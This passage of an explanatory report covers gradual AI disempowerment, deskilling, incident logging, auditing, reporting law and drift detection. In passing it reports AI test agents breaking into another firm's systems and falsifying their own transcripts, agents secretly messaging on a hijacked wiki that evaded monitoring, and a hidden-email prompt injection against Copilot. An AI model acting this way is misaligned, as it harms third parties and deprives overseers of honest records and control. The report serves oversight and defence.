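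Although the 19 doctors were experienced, probably none of them could have noticed the decline in their own work. Each did about 34 unassisted examinations in the later period. A typical doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and about eight at the new one, and chance alone would move the number by two or three. The patients could not have noticed either, since a missed growth may cause no symptoms for years.

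The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the drop. For example, the clinics did many more colonoscopies in the later period, which may have made the doctors more hurried. The drop could plausibly be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would deepen, level off or disappear with practice. Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting if the AI is always available and finds more growths than the doctors used to. The loss would matter most when the AI failed or when somebody needed to check it.

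Skills can also disappear in a way that no before-and-after study would detect. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work that they think AI will take over, and employers to stop paying for the training. A doctor who trained with AI from her first day has no earlier record of working without it to use as a comparison.

### Does the story have a mechanism?

Sceptics object that accounts like these list pressures without clearly explaining, step by step, how today's economy would become one that people can no longer steer. AI systems that understand the world well and do what their owners want might coordinate complicated societies better than people do. Inequality could grow enormously without humanity as a whole losing control. People could also ask an AI to forecast the results of an instruction before giving it, and withhold it if the forecast looked bad. If disaster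 depends on a particular weakness in these systems, researchers should be able to name it and test for it.

As a partial test, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income, its share of major corporate decisions, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of laws. But these measures show how much AI does, and they could change in the same way whether people were better or worse off. The researchers acknowledge that they often lack an external reference point, and they list how to tell helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same question for armed forces, where people might not detect a subtle loss of control until they had already given up their authority. It suggests that long-term studies might eventually reveal the loss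 earlier.

Nobody can yet publish a figure that would confirm or refute the forecast of a society-wide drift from human interests, so sceptics have good reason to place low confidence in it. The lack of visible symptoms so far can't count in the forecast's favour, but it provides little reassurance, because an unmeasured drift would look the same.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a forum post, uses history to object to Christiano's argument, without claiming that its objections are decisive. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he ruled out vinegar, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several attempts later, he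 went back to an ordinary diet. Dantzig and his contemporaries still used the method very successfully on other problems, which suggests that people can adopt a powerful method for pursuing measurable goals and drop it where it gives bad results.

Dantzig could easily tell that the diet his computer recommended was wrong. It included an absurd amount of vinegar, he saw it before he ate anything, and he would have had to follow it himself. He also remembered how to eat normally. If the computer had recommended a plausible diet that slightly raised his risk of heart disease, he might have followed it for 30 years. The precedent is reassuring about whether people would notice absurd results, but much less so about plausible ones that cause harm.

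### People may fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for leaving out resistance. In their scenarios, he argues, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster almost without opposition. But workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data. Many of the threatened workers are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier protesters were.

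Jedlička expects AI to divide societies. People whose income depends on AI would defend it, and people who lose work or independence would oppose it. He also argues that fear of a powerful future AI could disrupt society before any such system exists, and he calls this disruption a "social singularity". If enough people act on a forecast of disempowerment, they may keep the forecast from coming true.

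Countries will also differ, because the European Union, the United States and China have very different laws and institutions. These differences affect whether people notice a drift as well as whether they can resist it. A country that delegates slowly gives the others a comparison, which they would lack if every country delegated at once. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would lose economic power to the others, so the comparison might not last.

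Jedlička's criticism is a convincing objection to any smooth, worldwide slide. It is weaker evidence that people would notice the particular harms at issue here, because the machine breakers knew exactly what they were losing. He stresses that people respond to their interpretation of events, and that whom the public blames for layoffs matters more than what caused them. People could therefore protest fiercely against the wrong target, or protest over jobs without noticing a loss of judgment in public offices. They can also notice a harm and fail to stop it. Jedlička says the direct effects of the machine breaking were often short-lived.

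### How long it took to act on the ozone layer

Societies have recognised slow, widely spread harms before. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone high in the atmosphere, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chin uses the case as a precedent for environmental harm from AI and gives the dates of the first warning and the treaty. The table adds some of the steps before the warning and between it and the treaty.

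| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 1930s | Companies start to sell CFCs as a safe coolant |
| Late 1950s | British scientists start to measure ozone over Antarctica |
| 1974 | Researchers propose that CFCs could destroy ozone |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs from most spray cans |
| 1985 | The British scientists report severe thinning over Antarctica |
| 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals |
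| 1989 | The Montreal Protocol enters into force |

The treaty came 13 years after the first warning and more than 50 years after the harm began. Other cases took longer. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and half a century later many countries still allowed smoking in offices and bars. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

The ozone case gives some reason for hope. Governments agreed a worldwide treaty, despite commercial interests, to address a harm that nobody could see or feel. But they had unusual advantages. Scientists had a record that began before the worst damage, and their instruments did not depend on CFCs. Chemists could explain how the damage happened, and the few companies that made the chemicals could develop substitutes. Even so, a US satellite had recorded the low ozone values, and its software had flagged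 them as probable errors.

A drift in society would lack several of the ozone case's advantages. People might come to prefer the decisions AI makes for them, which never happened with a thinner ozone layer. AI's share of decisions has no agreed safe level, and the people who measure it may use AI to do so. Thirteen years is also a long time for a technology that companies are adopting this quickly. On balance, the ozone case gives more reason for hope about harms with a physical or financial record, such as lost income or worse health, than about lost judgment or changed values.

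A list of past slow harms, like the collections of AI incidents, leaves out any that nobody recognised. Jedlička similarly warns about survivorship bias, since having often escaped technological traps doesn't guarantee that societies will escape one involving machines more intelligent than people. He also accepts that some risks become clear only after a technology is deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change.

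### A slow build-up with a sudden end

A gradual failure can end suddenly. In Chin's account, AI could become embedded in a system over years before a sudden disaster, as automated trading did before the 2010 flash crash. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route also ends with a triggering event. In the second part of Christiano's 2019 argument, some AI systems learn to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Jedlička allows that the gradual scenarios could play out for a long time until unrest or revolution broke out without apparent warning.

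A steady decline can produce a sudden failure. For example, a public office might use AI to process benefit claims and have staff handle the 40 most urgent claims each day by hand when the system goes down. At first, staff can handle 100 a day, but this capacity shrinks by 10% a year as people leave or forget how to do the work. After eight years they can still handle 43, and no outage has caused harm. A year later they can handle only 39, and an ordinary outage leaves people without money for food.

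The managers may well blame the outage, although it was no worse than the earlier ones. Their record of outages was also misleading, because each one the staff got through looked like evidence that the office could cope.

A sudden end would be visible, but whether it restores the check on over-delegation depends on what is left to return to. In the 2010 flash crash, enough buyers returned for prices to recover. The benefits office can recover too, if it hires and trains people quickly or borrows staff from an office that still works by hand. If every office in the country has automated, there may be no staff to borrow.

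Smaller failures could give an earlier warning, but organisations that repair each one quickly may never suffer a failure large enough to make them question the whole arrangement. Without waiting for such a failure, the office can switch the system off for a day each year and compare the number of claims its staff complete by hand with the 100 they managed in the first year.

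## Logs, incident reports and audits for AI decisions

The benefits office could find out how much skill its staff had lost only by switching its system off for a day, because records of the system's work would not show it. But most proposals for making AI decisions traceable start with such records. The records would give each delegated decision a time, an author and an entry that someone can check later, as share trades and software releases already have.

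### Logs and identifiers

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose AI agents deal with one another, recommends logging each agent's actions, messages, intermediate results and context so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Each running copy of an agent would have its own permanent identifier, because a log that names only the model can't distinguish between identical copies. The framework also suggests naming the people accountable in advance, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive culprit afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that each agent carry credentials showing who authorised it, for what and until when.

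These records help people who already know that something went wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, gives a sample log entry whose outcome can be "completed", "failed" or "rejected". When the agent cancelled an order for pans that had already left the warehouse, this log would have shown "completed", as it would for every wrongful refusal by the refund system.

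Logs can also be incomplete or false. *Operational Identity* (2026), a paper on how systems keep track of which agent is which, summarises recent arguments that separate logs for each component are not enough when harm comes from a combination of components that nobody designed. One proposal is a ledger that reveals tampering. This is a sensible precaution because agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own transcripts. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity and logging schemes would work at scale.

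Attribution is harder when the victim and the log are in different organisations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim sees the harmful actions, while the company hosting the model holds records linking each request to a customer's account, so neither can connect the two alone. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* notes that a victim's decisions about telling insurers, clients or the police may depend on knowing who the attacker was.

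Chocron and colleagues propose tracing an AI agent to the account running it by planting a marker in the model host's logs. If an agent is harassing a shop's customers by message, for example, an authorised body such as the police sends a reply containing an unusual reference code. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code appears in the host's logs. The police then ask the host to search a few minutes of logs for the code, which leads to the account. In tests, this identified the right session almost every time if the agent's owner wasn't trying to evade it. For owners who rewrite incoming text, the researchers hide the marker in content that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual mix of topic and tone. The method can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model themselves, because no outside host has logs to search. It also requires someone to reach the agent while it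 is still active.

The host must also have kept the logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If OpenAI had kept its records for only 30 days, it would have deleted the evidence of the Medicare break-in before the Australian government heard about it on day 84. Investigating a five-year decline would require five years of logs, which are expensive to store and full of personal data.

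### What an incident record should contain

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups: the system's design, the conditions it ran in, and its mistakes in handling information and choosing actions. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documents with a change history, and details of the tools the agent used. A report should give the exact version of the system and a redacted log, while the developer keeps the full log for investigators who ask for it.

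EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described the attack but not the assistant's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether it mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognized them as suspicious and followed them anyway. These two faults would need different repairs.

Such a record explains a failure that somebody has already noticed. To show how well a company notices failures, it should also state how long the failure lasted before anyone recognised it, and who did so. For the kitchen equipment company's two failures, the entries would look like this:

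| Field | Kettle order | Refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the system | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| What changed beforehand | The layout of a supplier's price list | The company's products and customers |
| Cost | $220,000 | $219,600 |
| Time before anyone recognised it | About 20 minutes | More than five years |
| Who recognised it | The bank and the supplier | Nobody |

The refund column exists only because the example is invented. In a real company, nobody would have opened the record.

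### Incident databases

Public databases could let companies learn from one another's records. The OECD defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm, so a slow decline in the quality of decisions could qualify. But as Ezell and colleagues explain, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both find their cases in news articles, which mostly cover failures with a date and a victim. The entries also lack the logs and system details needed to establish a cause. Two crashes of the same type of self-driving car might be classified the same way even if one car braked unexpectedly and the other misread a stop sign.

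Incident counts can also mislead governments. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using the AI Incident Database and a UN index of online public services. When a country's index score rose by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any incident there the next year fell by about ten percentage points. Niu suggests that digitised administrations deal with errors internally, so fewer become public.

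The evidence is weak. The margin of error for the main estimate includes zero, and a stricter test relies on only six countries. Governments with good online services might simply make fewer mistakes. A country with no entries in the database may be safe or may just not be reporting its failures.

### Auditors and evaluators

Outside auditors can ask for records that public databases lack. An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside a company for a long period, with access to its systems and staff. The METR and Redwood Research investigators arrived at OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator already there in June might have learned that some staff knew about the agents' message board, even though OpenAI's incident managers had not found this out.

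Pandey describes two tests that an auditor could run on delegated decisions. The first is to submit the same request in different forms. One commercial system answered the same question about a user's access rights differently depending on whether it came through a web page or another program. The second is to change the factor that the system gives as its reason. Another system correctly flagged risky cases and attributed its decisions to geography, but its predictions hardly changed when testers changed the geography. An auditor who had read only the stored explanations would have learned the wrong reason. Pandey worked alone and doesn't name the systems, so nobody can check these cases.

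Auditors are best at finding kinds of fault they already know about. The audit of Wu's personal assistant, for example, was little help until somebody knew what to check. An auditor the company pays and can replace may also hesitate to look for new kinds of fault.

### Which failures the law would reveal in December 2026

Two hypothetical cases help test the reporting laws. In the first, an agent that a leading AI company is testing breaks into another firm's computers and copies private code. In the second, a lender's system rejects 2% of good applicants in its first year, and the figure rises steadily to 14% over five years.

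The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the supplier of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses borrowers, to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The report is due within 15 days of the supplier learning of the incident, or sooner in the gravest cases. The duty therefore starts only after somebody has noticed the harm.

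The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the Act, including Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules start, Article 73 has little or nothing to apply to.

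Even after 2027, the requirements will not apply to some older systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they will cover systems already on the market only if somebody substantially modifies them, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender whose software stays the same while its customers change could have the same kind of drift as the refund system, without any duty to report it.

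Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a code of practice signed by OpenAI sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code is voluntary.

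Lawyers disagree about whether these duties covered the attack on Hugging Face. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably fell outside them because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on sale. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. The model mainly responsible was never released, but agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which may help the case for a duty to report.

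California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use a "critical safety incident" as the trigger for reporting. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires that a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

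Arnold and Llerena conclude that the attack on Hugging Face arguably did not qualify as a reportable incident. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found falsified transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception, but somebody would still have to show an increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need a full investigation to settle such questions, although a report is meant to give regulators the facts they need to start one.

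| Law | Break-in by a test agent | Five-year decline at a lender |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed before the model's release; probably reportable afterwards if the harm is serious | No, unless somebody traces the harm to a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because a test agent of this kind is not a high-risk system | Not yet; from December 2027, only if the system is covered and the harm meets the definition |
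| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Arguably not | No, because the laws apply to developers of the most advanced models, not to lenders |

The lender might have to report some kinds of decline after 2027. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes a 2025 draft that counts breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents only if they are significant and large in scale. AI CERTs, a certification company, says the draft's examples include biased credit scoring that systematically excludes certain groups. The lender might therefore have to report the extra errors if most of the wrongly rejected applicants were over 70, but probably not if the errors affected everyone equally. The Commission had still not published the final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers the law after the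 July changes.

People can also complain to the AI Office directly. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an online form for people and organisations, who have to identify themselves and describe what happened. An applicant who received an ordinary-looking rejection would have nothing to describe. A separate channel lets insiders report anonymously, which would suit a failure like Horizon, where employees knew about the fault and managers denied it. But it covers only general-purpose models and systems the AI Office supervises.

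### Early signs of under-reporting

Evidence on compliance is limited, and the best-documented case is not reassuring. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki for two months and posted roughly 18,000 messages to one another there. TNW reports that outside researchers discovered this after all the monitoring in place had missed it. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it. The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, so outsiders can't judge whether it arrived without undue delay. It is unclear whether any deadline applied, since nobody has shown that the posts did measurable damage.

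The authorities have been slow too. Months after EU countries were due to name their AI supervisors, only a handful had given the Commission a confirmed point of contact, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In the United States, a company that does report to a state has to give little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about models that companies use only internally.

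### Comparisons that could catch drift

A company can keep a comparison group by sending a random share of cases to people or to its older software. Reviewers then check a sample from each group without knowing who or what decided the case. If the company wants only a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂ in the share of correct decisions, the number of cases it needs in each group is roughly:

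n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. If clerks decide 95% of cases correctly and the system's accuracy has fallen to 94%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 8,200 cases in each group.

| Clerks' correct decisions | System's correct decisions | Cases needed in each group |
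|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 430 |
| 95% | 93% | 2,200 |
| 95% | 94% | 8,200 |
| 95% | 94.5% | 31,200 |

A one-point fall in accuracy, from 95% to 94%, means a fifth more wrong decisions. A bank that makes 100,000 decisions a month and leaves a tenth to clerks would have enough cases to detect this within a month. The kitchen equipment company handles only 1,000 refund requests a month, so it would need almost seven years. Reviewing both groups would take about 2,700 hours at ten minutes a case. If reviewers misjudge one case in 20, the gap they observe shrinks and the company needs about 17,400 cases in each group.

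If the older rules are a program, the company can get the answer much more cheaply by running them in the background on the same cases and having reviewers read only those where the two systems' decisions differ. Suppose that they differ on 5% of yes-or-no decisions, and that the new system is wrong in 3% of all cases and the old one in the other 2%. About 3,900 cases would be enough, and reviewers would read about 200 of them. But the old rules may go out of date for the same reason as the new system. If both make the same mistakes on new kinds of customer, the company will see no difference. Clerks are more expensive, but they can ask a customer what happened, and handling some cases keeps them able to take over if the system fails.

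Many companies instead keep a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers and rerun it every few months. This catches changes in the software, but it would have missed the refund system's decline, because the software never changed and would have passed the same test every time. To detect this kind of drift, a company has to compare the error rate in fresh, randomly chosen cases with a fixed baseline, which is the error rate that reviewers measured in the past.

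Some errors only show up with time, so the company should review decisions after a fixed delay. Suppose that a third of wrongful refusals come to light within six months and two-thirds within a year. If a manager compares this spring's decisions with last spring's, the recent ones will look better even if the system hasn't improved. She can avoid this by checking each month's decisions exactly a year later. A lender also has to approve a small random share of the applicants its system would reject, since it can't otherwise learn whether they would have repaid. Pandey describes a ranking system whose clicks rose while users' long-term engagement declined. Staff found the problem after several weeks, partly by checking whether the items with the most clicks also had lasting value to users.

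Outside researchers may measure something the company never thought of, as they did with illness in the hospital data. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators of serious incidents on-site access or special connections to a model. Researchers who study drift need much the same access, but before anyone has identified an incident.

### Why companies may not want to know

Logs, incident reports and audits all cost money, and some of the records are sensitive. Logs may contain customers' private messages, and system documents may reveal how a product works. Redaction and supervised access reduce the risk of exposure but add to the cost.

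Measurement can also create a legal risk. A lender that discovers it has wrongly rejected 14% of good applicants has produced evidence for anyone who sues it, which would not exist if it had never checked. Blameless postmortems protect engineers from punishment by their employer, but the employer can still be sued. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that disclose voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. They also warn that companies have a reason to do fewer or weaker risk assessments if an assessment triggers the duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. They suggest letting companies submit some reports in anonymous or combined form.

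Publishing an error rate can put an insurer at a disadvantage if its rivals don't measure theirs. Suppose one of ten insurers publishes an error rate of 6% and the other nine publish nothing. Customers may well conclude that the first insurer is the careless one, although the others may be making more mistakes. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring all ten to recheck the same number of randomly chosen claims each year, after the same delay, and publish the results. The regulator would have to choose the claims itself or send inspectors to repeat some of the checks, because otherwise an insurer could lower its reported error rate by reviewing its own decisions leniently.
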